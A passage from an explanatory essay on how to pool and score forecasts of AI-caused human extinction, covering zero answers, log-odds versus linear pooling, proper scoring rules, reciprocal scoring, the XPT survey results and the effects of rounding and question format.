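The conversion is 1 − (1 − r)^78, where r is the yearly risk. It is reliable for the median because it keeps the answers in the same order. It overstates the mean because it compounds the average yearly risk instead of averaging the compounded risks, as in the earlier example of yearly risks of 1% and 0.001%. The mean of the XPT's forecasts for 2100 must therefore be below 8.9%.

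Zeros were far more common in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where they made up 25% of answers about an extremely bad outcome. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and an interquartile range of 19 percentage points for the main question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Most people choose round numbers, so the middle half of the answers probably ran from 1% to 20%, which would mean that at most a quarter were zero. Answers of 100% must be much rarer. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that only 3% of respondents in 2016 gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50%, though the share was larger in 2022.

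In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much less progress AI would have made in the past decade with half as much funding, computing power or other inputs. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that respondents had misunderstood the question.

### Should an analyst leave zeros out?

One analyst of the XPT data excluded the zeros as nonsensical, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. Sevilla would ignore them as unserious. If either is right, leaving out a zero discards no information.

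The same analyst also supposed that the respondents meant an astronomically low risk, which is a reason to keep them in the pool with a very small number. Dropping them treats them as if they agreed with everyone else, when their answers make clear that they don't.

Dropping zeros can also raise the pooled forecast when a panel member becomes more sceptical. If the panel's most sceptical member says one in a billion, the log-odds pool is 0.10%. If that person instead says zero, the analyst drops the answer and the pool rises to 3.2%. Answers just above zero keep their full influence. The XPT's smallest non-zero answer was about one in 100 billion, and one such answer lowers the log-odds pool of the 156 non-zero answers by about 12%. Roughly eight of those answers were below one in a million.

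Leaving out answers of zero can greatly change even a published median. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. Excluding the quarter who answered zero, all of whom thought the risk negligible, would raise that 48% to 64% and the median to at least 10%.

Dropping ones as well as zeros changes the result only if someone has answered 100%, although it sounds fairer than dropping zeros alone. The next table compares the options for the panel and for the same panel with a sixth member who is certain of extinction.

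| Answers dropped | Panel: linear pool | Panel: log-odds pool | With a sixth at 100%: linear pool | With a sixth at 100%: log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 0% | 26.9% | no value |
| Zeros | 15.3% | 3.2% | 32.2% | 100% |
| Zeros and ones | 15.3% | 3.2% | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| The lowest and the highest | 3.7% | 1.0% | 15.3% | 3.2% |

In the original panel nobody says 100%, so a rule against "both extremes" removes only the sceptic. In the XPT, too, it would remove answers only at the low end, because the highest forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was about 92%. Symmetric trimming is fairer to the two camps because it removes equal numbers from each end, but it can greatly lower an average that depends on a few high answers. It cuts the panel's average from 12.2% to 3.7%, a serious loss to someone who believes that the respondent at 50% may have the right model of AI.

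There would be a better case for excluding answers on grounds other than how extreme they are. An analyst might discard the answers of anyone who gave extinction from AI a higher probability than extinction from all causes, or who failed a check on whether they had read the question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tests a related idea by ranking thirty forecasts on several indicators of quality and keeping the best ten or twenty. Several of these selections significantly improved on the average of all thirty, although the median was harder to improve. Selecting for quality would keep a carefully argued answer of 0% but might remove a 50% that someone typed without thinking.

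### Weighting people by their record

An analyst can weight each person's forecast by past accuracy instead of deciding whom to exclude. The best-known method is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions about quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give ranges instead of single figures, and the analyst scores how well the ranges match the truth and how informative they are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose ranges match the truth too poorly get no weight. The pooled forecast is a weighted average.

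It is hard to find test questions that show who understands AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Weighting forecasters by that accuracy would therefore tend to leave the balance between sceptics and pessimists roughly unchanged.

Learning weights is especially hard for log-odds pooling, because the penalty for a confident error can be unlimited. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows this with two experts and a sequence of questions that an adversary designs. Whichever expert starts with at least half the weight gives a tiny probability to something that then happens, while the other expert says 50%. If that tiny probability is two in a billion and the weights are equal, the log-odds pool is about one in 22,000. Its logarithmic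 penalty is 10, compared with 0.7 for the other expert and 1.4 for a linear pool. If the other expert then makes no mistakes, the analyst can never recover the loss. With a longer sequence, the adversary can make the first error proportionally worse, so the analyst's average shortfall per question doesn't shrink.

Neyman and Roughgarden avoid this result by assuming that the experts are calibrated, so an expert who gives an outcome a tiny probability is rarely wrong about it. Over T questions, their method's total expected shortfall compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight grows only in proportion to √T × log T, so the average shortfall per question tends to zero. The guarantee still holds if experts understate probabilities by up to some constant factor. It doesn't cover an expert who gives 0% to something that can happen, because that understates the probability by an infinite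 factor.

### Guarantees against the worst case

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study what an analyst can guarantee without knowing the experts' track records. They assume that up to k of n experts may be trying to mislead, that the honest ones are equally accurate, and that each expert reports only "high" or "low". The analyst wants to minimize the worst-case shortfall compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they arise. If the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and the share of adversaries isn't too large, the best rule is a trimmed mean, which drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest.

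This result justifies trimming, but trimming can still produce extreme forecasts. With ten experts and two possible adversaries, three reports of "high" give a forecast of 17%, and two give exactly 0%. Under squared error, Guo and Kong derive a rule that keeps forecasts away from 0% and 100%. If the prior probability is 50% and honest experts are right 80% of the time, the rule never gives a forecast below 27% for the same ten experts. To use this rule, the analyst needs to know the prior probability and the experts' accuracy. Without either, always answering 50% gives the best guarantee. Guo and Kong also find that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage when experts can report a wider range of numbers, as in an AI survey.

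Other work assumes that every expert is calibrated. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) describe two weather forecasters. Over 90 days, say, one gives a 2/3 chance of rain for the last 30 days and 1/3 before that, while the other gives 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 afterwards. If both are calibrated, it rained on two thirds of the first 30 days and two thirds of the last 30, but never in the middle 30, when both said 1/3. The right forecast for those middle days is 0%, but any average, median or trimmed mean of the two forecasts would be 1/3.

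Calibration rarely determines the answer so completely. Guo and colleagues therefore look for the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff across all the possibilities that calibration allows. They prove that, with exactly calibrated experts, this rule does at least as well as following the best single expert. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, combine calibrated experts into a new one that is also calibrated. A computer can do this efficiently if the new expert may randomize its forecasts, but without randomization the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Both approaches require knowing how the experts' forecasts vary across many cases, which a single set of answers about extinction doesn't show.

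*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a formula, based on log odds, that combines two experts' forecasts using only the probabilities they report. If the experts' evidence is independent given the underlying situation, the formula's expected squared error is at most 0.0255 above that of someone who knows exactly how the evidence arises. That limit is equivalent to a typical gap of 16 percentage points between the formula's forecast and that person's, so the guarantee is too coarse to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 10%. If the analyst knows nothing about how the experts' evidence is related, no formula has a better guarantee than answering 50% whatever the experts report.

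## The case for making false certainty costly

Trimming, replacing and reweighting all start from answers forecasters have already given. An organizer who hasn't yet collected answers can try to prevent careless zeros by paying forecasters according to a score that penalizes such zeros.

The most obvious scoring rule rewards false certainty. It gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, so someone who says 20% scores 0.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while 5% scores 0.80 and zero scores 0.83, the highest possible average. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is less than 50% likely maximizes their expected score by reporting exactly zero.

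A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, but their penalties for a false zero differ greatly.

### What a false zero costs

Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and q the one they report. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

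p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is the expected penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 1% and reports zero therefore expects a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001. If a sponsor paid $1,000 for a perfect score and nothing for the worst possible one, reporting zero would cost this forecaster ten cents on average.

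Even that small loss is rarely visible. The event doesn't happen in 99 cases out of 100, and in those cases the zero scores slightly better than the honest 1%. A forecaster who answered 68 unrelated questions of this kind with zeros would more likely than not still be ahead of one who answered 1% each time.

Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the honest report is again the best one. The cost of misreporting is

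p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

As q approaches zero, p/q grows without limit, and so does the penalty. A false zero has an infinite expected penalty even if the forecaster thinks the event has only a one in a billion chance.

| Report by someone who believes 1% | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
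| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

If a forecaster believes the probability is 1%, the Brier score gives a report of zero no worse an expected penalty than a report of 2%. The logarithmic score distinguishes the two, but its infinite penalty applies only to an exact zero. The forecaster can avoid it by reporting one in a million, which adds 0.082 to the expected penalty and still strongly pulls a log-odds pool towards zero.

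Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for forecasts of disasters that could end humanity, because a forecaster who calls something impossible that then happens can recover under a Brier score but never under a logarithmic one. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows the difference by scoring several forecasts of a football match that Brazil wins. A forecaster who had been certain of a draw gets the worst possible Brier score, −1 on a scale where higher is better, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

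The same example includes a zero that the logarithmic score doesn't penalise. One forecaster gave 50% to a win, 50% to a draw and 0% to a defeat. Another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. They got the same logarithmic score because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. The second forecaster got no credit for whatever they knew about Brazil's chances of losing. They did get a better Brier score (0.19 against 0.25, where lower is better), but only because they spread the remaining probability more evenly, whether or not they had a better reason to.

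A proper scoring rule can't discourage people from answering zero when they sincerely believe it. Someone who is certain that AI won't cause extinction expects no penalty for saying so under either rule. Scoring can only change the answers of people who round down, answer carelessly or want to sound decisive.

Some scholars would go further and penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Such a rule would no longer be proper. If an organizer multiplied the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happened, a forecaster who believed 1% would do best by reporting 9.2%. A forecaster who believed zero would still report zero. Karger and colleagues object that skewed scores would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They would collect unbiased forecasts and let policymakers decide how much worse it is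 to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

### Limits on what forecasters may report

An infinite penalty is impractical because it can't be collected, and because a single typing error would make a forecaster's average score infinitely bad permanently. Metaculus, which bases all its scores on the logarithmic score, therefore accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions. For questions about quantities or dates, it adds a small uniform layer to each forecast so no value in the range gets zero probability density.

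With this limit, the smallest expected loss from dismissing a 1% risk is 0.014 nats, which comes from reporting 0.1%. (A nat is the unit of a logarithmic score that uses natural logarithms.) That is about two points on Metaculus's Baseline scale, where an answer of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. But a forecaster who reports 0.1% for an event that happens scores −897. The median score on yes/no questions was +17 in November 2023, so it would take about 53 median scores to offset that. The full penalty applies only if the forecast stood for the question's whole life, because Metaculus averages scores over time. A forecaster who held 0.1% for a tenth of that period and had no forecast for the rest would score about −90.

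The limit also means that a log-odds pool can always be calculated, but the platform loses information about very small risks. Anyone who believes the probability is below 0.1% does best by reporting the floor, so a forecaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a billion give the same answer. The median superforecaster in the XPT put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, a thousandth of Metaculus's floor. If forecasters with low estimates regularly report the floor, the pooled forecast is biased upward, because neither a linear pool nor a log-odds pool can fall below it.

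Metaculus chose logarithmic over Brier scoring because it wants to forecast rare but consequential events. But its tournament prizes limit the penalty for false certainty. Each forecaster's share of the money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, which compares their logarithmic scores with everyone else's, and a negative total earns nothing. Suppose a tournament had only one question, and every forecaster believed the probability was 1%. If they all reported 1%, they would all have a Peer score of zero and win nothing. If one of them reported 0.1% instead, that forecaster would have a 99% chance of finishing slightly ahead of everyone else and taking all the money. Metaculus calls the method essentially proper for tournaments with enough independent questions, where a single gamble matters less.

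*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open and similar sites was not proper, and that forecasters could improve their expected score by reporting a much higher probability than they believed. Questions that close as soon as an event happens can create this incentive. Suppose a question runs for two days, and the event has a 10% chance of happening on each day if it hasn't happened already. On the first morning, the probability that it will happen within the two days is 19%. If the site averages the Brier score only over the days the question was open, the first day's forecast counts fully when the event happens that day and only half otherwise. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 26% on the first day. Metaculus avoids this by filling the remaining days with scores of zero.

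Ranking forecasters against one another also gives them a reason to submit false certainties. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on questions she has answered herself, so that her own forecasts look better by comparison. If an analyst later pools all the accounts' answers, the pool might contain dozens of near-zeros that nobody believed.

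Prediction markets replace the score with profit. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, someone who thinks a share is underpriced expects to profit by buying it. A trader who is wrong loses the price of the share, so the penalty is limited. According to a proposal for an *extreme probabilities project*, markets also find it very difficult to go beyond about 95%, and prices are distorted from about 90%. Interest rates can explain part of this. If a bank pays 4% a year, a share that pays $1 in a year is worth at most about 96 cents, even to someone certain of winning. The market would then show a risk of about 4% when its traders believed there was none. *Scoring Rules* notes that ranking forecasters by profit discourages them from forecasting on long-term questions. Lending traders money for such bets can help, but the results depend heavily on the terms of the loan.

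### Matching the score to the pool

Under the logarithmic score, as noted earlier, averaging log odds guarantees the largest improvement on a randomly chosen expert, and averaging probabilities does so under the Brier score. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that each proper score has its own pooling rule with this guarantee. The link is the forecaster's stake in the outcome, meaning how much better they score if the event happens than if it doesn't. For someone who reports p, the stakes are

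Brier score: p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

Logarithmic score: ln p − ln(1 − p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The matching pool is the forecast whose stake equals the average of the experts' stakes. Under the Brier score, averaging the stakes means averaging the probabilities, which is linear pooling. Under the logarithmic score, the stakes are the log odds, so averaging them is log-odds pooling.

Neyman and Roughgarden justify the pairing with a subcontracting example. An analyst who will be paid according to the score of a single forecast hires n experts, pays each one nth of what that expert's own forecast would have earned, and keeps the difference. If the analyst uses the matching pool, the profit is the same whether or not the event happens, and it is positive unless all the experts agree.

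No other forecast guarantees as much, because a rival with an equal or better guarantee would have to score at least as well as the pool in both outcomes. Someone who believed the pooled probability could then report the rival without lowering their score, which is impossible under a proper score.

For two experts who say 0.1% and 10%, the next table compares each pool with copying one of the experts at random.

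| Pool | Score | Change in penalty if the event happens | Change if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5.05% | Brier | 0.0025 lower | 0.0025 lower |
| Log-odds, 1.04% | Brier | 0.075 higher | 0.005 lower |
| Linear, 5.05% | Logarithmic | 1.62 lower | 0.001 lower |
| Log-odds, 1.04% | Logarithmic | 0.043 lower | 0.043 lower |

An analyst should therefore choose the score and the pooling rule together, but pairing log-odds pooling with the Brier score is a worse mismatch than pairing linear pooling with the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, linear pooling never does worse than a randomly chosen expert does on average, because the logarithm of an average is at least as high as the average of the logarithms, though its guaranteed gain is smaller than that of log-odds pooling. Under the Brier score, log-odds pooling can do worse than a randomly chosen expert does on average,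 as it does here when the event happens.

Zeros make that mismatch worse because the Brier score gives a forecaster almost no reason to distinguish 1% from zero, yet a single zero overrides everyone else's forecast in a log-odds pool. An organizer who plans to average log odds should score forecasters logarithmically, or at least warn them that the difference between 1% and zero matters.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove another property of the matching pool that helps explain the veto. Of all the values the true probability could take, the pooled forecast is the one at which the experts would lose least, on average, by having reported their own forecasts instead of the true probability. Under the logarithmic score, an expert who said 0% loses an infinite amount unless the true probability is exactly zero, so only a pool of zero keeps the average finite. If another expert said 100%, the average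 loss is infinite whatever the true probability is.

Experts can also exploit the guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden rederive Chun and Shachter's result that experts scored by the same rule on a yes/no question can always gain by colluding. In the example, both could report 1.04% and lower their combined logarithmic penalty by 0.085 whether or not the event happened. The organizer would see identical forecasts, even though one expert thought the event a hundred times as likely as the other did.

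### Why payment fails for extinction

So far, the forecasters could collect their rewards whatever happened. Suppose that someone who believes p has only a chance s of being alive to collect if the event happens, but is sure to collect if it doesn't. For a reward S(q, outcome), the expected payment is

p × s × S(q, yes) + (1 − p) × S(q, no)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected payment of someone who is sure to collect and whose odds are s times as large. Under any proper score, the best report therefore has odds of

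s × p/(1 − p)

AI experts in the XPT gave a median probability of 12% to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. A forecaster who believed that and had a 90% chance of surviving such a catastrophe would do best by reporting 10.9%, which is a tolerable distortion. For extinction, the chance of survival is zero, so the best report is also zero, however worried the forecaster is. The XPT, however, counted any fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, which leaves a survival chance of at most about one in 1.6 million. A selfish forecaster who believed the probability of extinction was 10% should then report about one in 14 million.

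A logarithmic score doesn't deter forecasts of zero when forecasters wouldn't survive the event to see their scores. They see scores only if the event doesn't happen, and then someone who honestly said 10% gets a penalty of 0.105 while someone who said zero gets none, so the score rewards the forecasts it was meant to deter.

Paying a bet on extinction in advance would reveal little about either side's beliefs unless they agreed very precisely on interest rates. A sceptic could give a worried forecaster $100 today, and the forecaster or their heirs would repay it with a premium if humanity still exists in 2100. Without interest, someone who put extinction at 10% would agree to repay up to $111. Interest over 74 years would add far more than that premium. At 4% a year, $100 grows to about $1,800, and increasing the rate to 4.15% raises the repayment as much as a 10% risk of extinction does.

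Delayed results weaken incentives even when survival isn't in doubt. Karger and colleagues expect forecasters who must wait 10 or 20 years for a result to feel less accountable for their accuracy. They cite Tetlock's finding that people, especially those who interpret events through one big idea, make bolder, more theory-driven forecasts when feedback is slow.

Forecasts about the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, are easier to reward because people can still be alive to see the outcome. In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score a related XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does affirm it, their logarithmic penalties will be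 4.6 and 2.4, and anyone who said zero will have an infinite penalty. If he doesn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09. A forecaster who expects transformative AI to kill everyone soon after it arrives, or to make money worthless, still has less reason to care about the payment.

Organizers can use such questions to build up to the one about extinction. Karger and colleagues propose "conditional trees", which break a distant event into earlier steps. One of their invented examples starts with whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030 and continues with whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045. The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the answers. A forecaster who wants to report zero overall must give zero at the end of every branch they think possible, including the one with powerful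 AI and explosive growth. Scores can reward care at the early steps, and writing out the branches may make people reconsider a quick zero. But the final step is still a question about catastrophe and has the same payment problem.

### Paying people to predict one another

Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organizer randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. The organizer can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. If forecasters believe the other team is well informed and trying hard to find the truth, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate.

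The method can also reward forecasters who don't do the work. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They can enter zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. If all three enter zero, none of them gains by changing their answer alone, so they could settle on zero and win the prize. Karger and colleagues rule out agreement on zero or 100 million by assuming that at least one person, Anna, always does the careful work, and that everyone who does so reaches the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the careful work to match her.

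In practice, the proposal relies on recruiting superforecasters with reputations to protect, keeping the teams anonymous and monitoring their discussions. Large teams are meant to stop forecasters from ignoring evidence that their opponents might not have. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should take it into account.

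The paper's formal model also shows how a shared error survives. Forecasters care about being right, with strength α, and about matching the average forecast, with strength π, which the organizer can raise by offering bigger prizes. Their best report is

α/(α + π) × own estimate of the truth + π/(α + π) × expected average of the others

If everyone's evidence is unbiased, the two estimates match and the prize does no harm. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to average 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best report is then 3.25%. If the others are wrong, the prize rewards the one forecaster who has noticed for moving most of the way to the mistaken estimate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

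Reciprocal scoring also doesn't automatically penalize zeros. Karger and colleagues suggest prizes based on the squared distance from the other team's median. If that median is 1%, the penalty for predicting zero is 0.0001, as negligible as for a false zero under the Brier score. Measuring the distance in log odds would make the penalty infinite. The XPT also asked participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so someone could answer 0% for extinction and still earn a high reciprocal score by correctly predicting that others would answer 0.38% or 3%.

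### What the XPT found

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median probabilities of extinction from AI for all participants and for the top fifth by reciprocal score.

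| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The difference is large, especially among the experts, whose median for 2100 falls by a factor of more than twelve. If forecasters who are better at predicting people are also better at predicting AI, an analyst should give the lower forecasts more weight. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the correlation holds for questions about 2100. In the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions was not clearly related to beliefs about long-run risk.

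Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their colleagues' opinions.

The scale could also have contributed. If an organizer measures errors in percentage points, as in the 2022 proposal, people who assume others think as they do will score well when their own answers are low. If the group's median is 0.38%, someone who believes 0.088% and projects that onto the group is off by 0.3 points, while someone who believes 10% and does the same is off by 9.6 points. The first person looks like the better judge of others, although both made the same mistake, and neither result is evidence about AI.

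Karger and colleagues' published analysis of the XPT found a mistake of this kind among the people most worried about AI, who overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. The most worried participants' own forecasts were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. That would be a reason to discount the highest forecasts somewhat. But a participant who answers zero for 2100 gets just as little feedback, and people can overestimate how worried others are without overestimating the risk.

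## What respondents mean by zero or one, and how the question shapes it

Scoring can discourage careless zeros only while people are still answering, so an analyst with a finished survey has to work out what its zeros mean. Someone who entered 0% for human extinction from AI may believe it can't happen, may have rounded down a tiny probability, or may reject the question and have typed zero as a protest or to reach the next page. An answer of 100% could likewise be a belief that extinction is certain, a rounded 99.8% or a protest.

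Each reading implies a different range for the probability behind the answer. If the respondent believes the event is impossible, the probability is exactly zero. If the form accepts only whole percentages, a rounded zero means anything below 0.5%. A refusal reveals no probability, so the range is 0% to 100%. The table applies these ranges to the zero in the five-person panel (0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%) and leaves the other four answers unchanged.

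| What the 0% meant | Probability behind it | Linear pool | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Rounded to the nearest 1% | 0% to 0.5% | 12.2% to 12.3% | 1% | 0% to 2.2% |
| Rounded to the nearest 10% | 0% to 5% | 12.2% to 13.2% | 1% to 5% | 0% to 3.5% |
| Rounded to the nearest 50% | 0% to 25% | 12.2% to 17.2% | 1% to 10% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Refusal | 0% to 100% | 12.2% to 32.2% | 1% to 10% | 0% to 100% |

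Whether a respondent meant "impossible" or "below half a percent" matters when an analyst averages log odds, but hardly matters when the analyst averages probabilities. Knowing that the respondent meant "0% to 0.5%" is little help with log odds, because the range includes arbitrarily small probabilities and gives no reason to choose 0.4% over one in a billion.

Leaving out refusals, as is usual, gives the panel a linear pool of 15.3% and a log-odds pool of 3.2%. Both figures are likely to be somewhat high, because people who object to questions about AI catastrophe are probably more sceptical than average.

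### How people round

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, describe substantial "heaping" of answers at multiples of 10 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers have long worried about the heap at 50. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people who answer 50% mean only "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. If the panel's respondent at 50% meant only that, and the analyst dropped the answer, the average would fall from 12.2% to 2.8%. That is a larger change than any interpretation of the zero would make, short of treating it as a refusal.

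Manski and Molinari (2010) treated rounding as a problem of partial information, according to a review of the field in *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026). The analyst works with an interval instead of guessing the exact number behind an answer. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) gives the example of someone who rounds to the nearest 5%. Their answer of 5% means only that their probability is between 2.5% and 7.5%. Their answer of zero means it is between 0% and 2.5%, because a probability can't be negative.

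If a share z of respondents answered zero, and each zero could mean anything up to u, the average could be higher than the recorded one by at most z × u. A quarter of the answers to AI Impacts' 2022 question about extremely bad outcomes were zero, and the average was 14%. If the people who answered zero rounded to the nearest whole percent, each zero could mean up to 0.5%, which would raise the average by at most 0.125 percentage points. If they rounded to the nearest ten percent, each zero could mean up to 5%, and the limit is 1.25 points. The other answers contain rounding errors too, but those can go in either direction and partly cancel.

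The right width for the interval depends on the person. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) found that each respondent's pattern of rounding was quite stable across the 2002 to 2014 waves of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. A person's other answers are therefore a clue to what they mean by zero. Someone who writes 3% and 97% elsewhere probably means less than 0.5%, while someone who only ever writes 0, 50 or 100 could mean anything up to 25%.

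About half of the respondents rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten around 40% may therefore still distinguish 0% from 2%. This is mildly reassuring about zeros in AI surveys, although people have had more practice thinking about their own health and finances than about the end of humanity.

### Eleven orders of magnitude

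Rounding to whole percentages can't explain the zeros in the XPT, because participants also entered probabilities far below 1%. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) was surprised to find any exact zeros among the forecasts.

The 88 superforecasters' non-zero probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 spanned about eleven orders of magnitude. On a chart with a linear scale, the answers at or below the median of 0.38% look like a single clump, but some of them differed by factors of thousands or millions. The AI experts' answers to this question were closer together, and all but two fell between about one in a thousand and near certainty. On extinction by 2030, however, the experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

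Log-odds pooling treats the gap between one in a million and one in 100 billion as being as large as the gap between 50% and 0.001%. Respondents probably didn't intend so large a difference. A person who finds extinction absurdly unlikely might type a decimal point and five zeros, or ten zeros, or just "0", and the choice may reflect typing habits more than evidence. If so, an exact zero means much the same as many of the small probabilities other respondents gave.

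### Five percent or one in 15 million

Striking evidence that people have trouble with small probabilities comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. The organizers asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the research website Prolific, about the same risks. When they answered in percentages, their median forecasts were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

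The organizers then gave the same group a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Percentages | "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
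| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts give 1 in 30 million as the answer for extinction from any cause, but that was the figure for AI.

The new form replaced percentages with odds and added examples, many of them of very rare events. Either change could have moved the answers, and being asked a second time may also have prompted some people to revise. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One suspected the switch from percentages, because people mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections, where the numbers run from about 5% to 95%, and see odds in contexts such as lotteries. On this view, someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" would write 2% when asked for a percentage and one in many millions when asked for odds. Another reader thought that a list of very rare events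 would pull answers down more than the switch to odds.

Separating the effect of the odds format from the effect of the examples would take four groups, who would answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. The survey had only two of these groups. A reader proposed a variation in which one group sees rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another sees odds for common events only, down to the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the second group still gave odds of one in millions, the odds format would be the cause.

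A follow-up by the institute at least partly supports the explanation based on examples. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the follow-up in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents simply chose the lowest number that remained. Karger didn't know whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to convey that the risk was very low. If they just meant "very low", they were using the lowest number as other people use 0%, and the researchers had chosen that number.

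AI Impacts doubts that the experiment undermines its own surveys, in which the median risk is usually 5%. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers can't all be failed attempts to enter a tiny number. AI Impacts adds that if reflection on rare events lowered people's estimates, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI should give lower numbers, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

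The point about whole numbers has some merit, but the college graduates in the XPT's survey also gave a median of 5% before giving 1 in 15 million. The comparison with people who have thought more about the subject is weaker than it looks, because worried people have more reason to think about it. Nobody knows which of the graduates' two answers is closer to the truth, or to what they believed.

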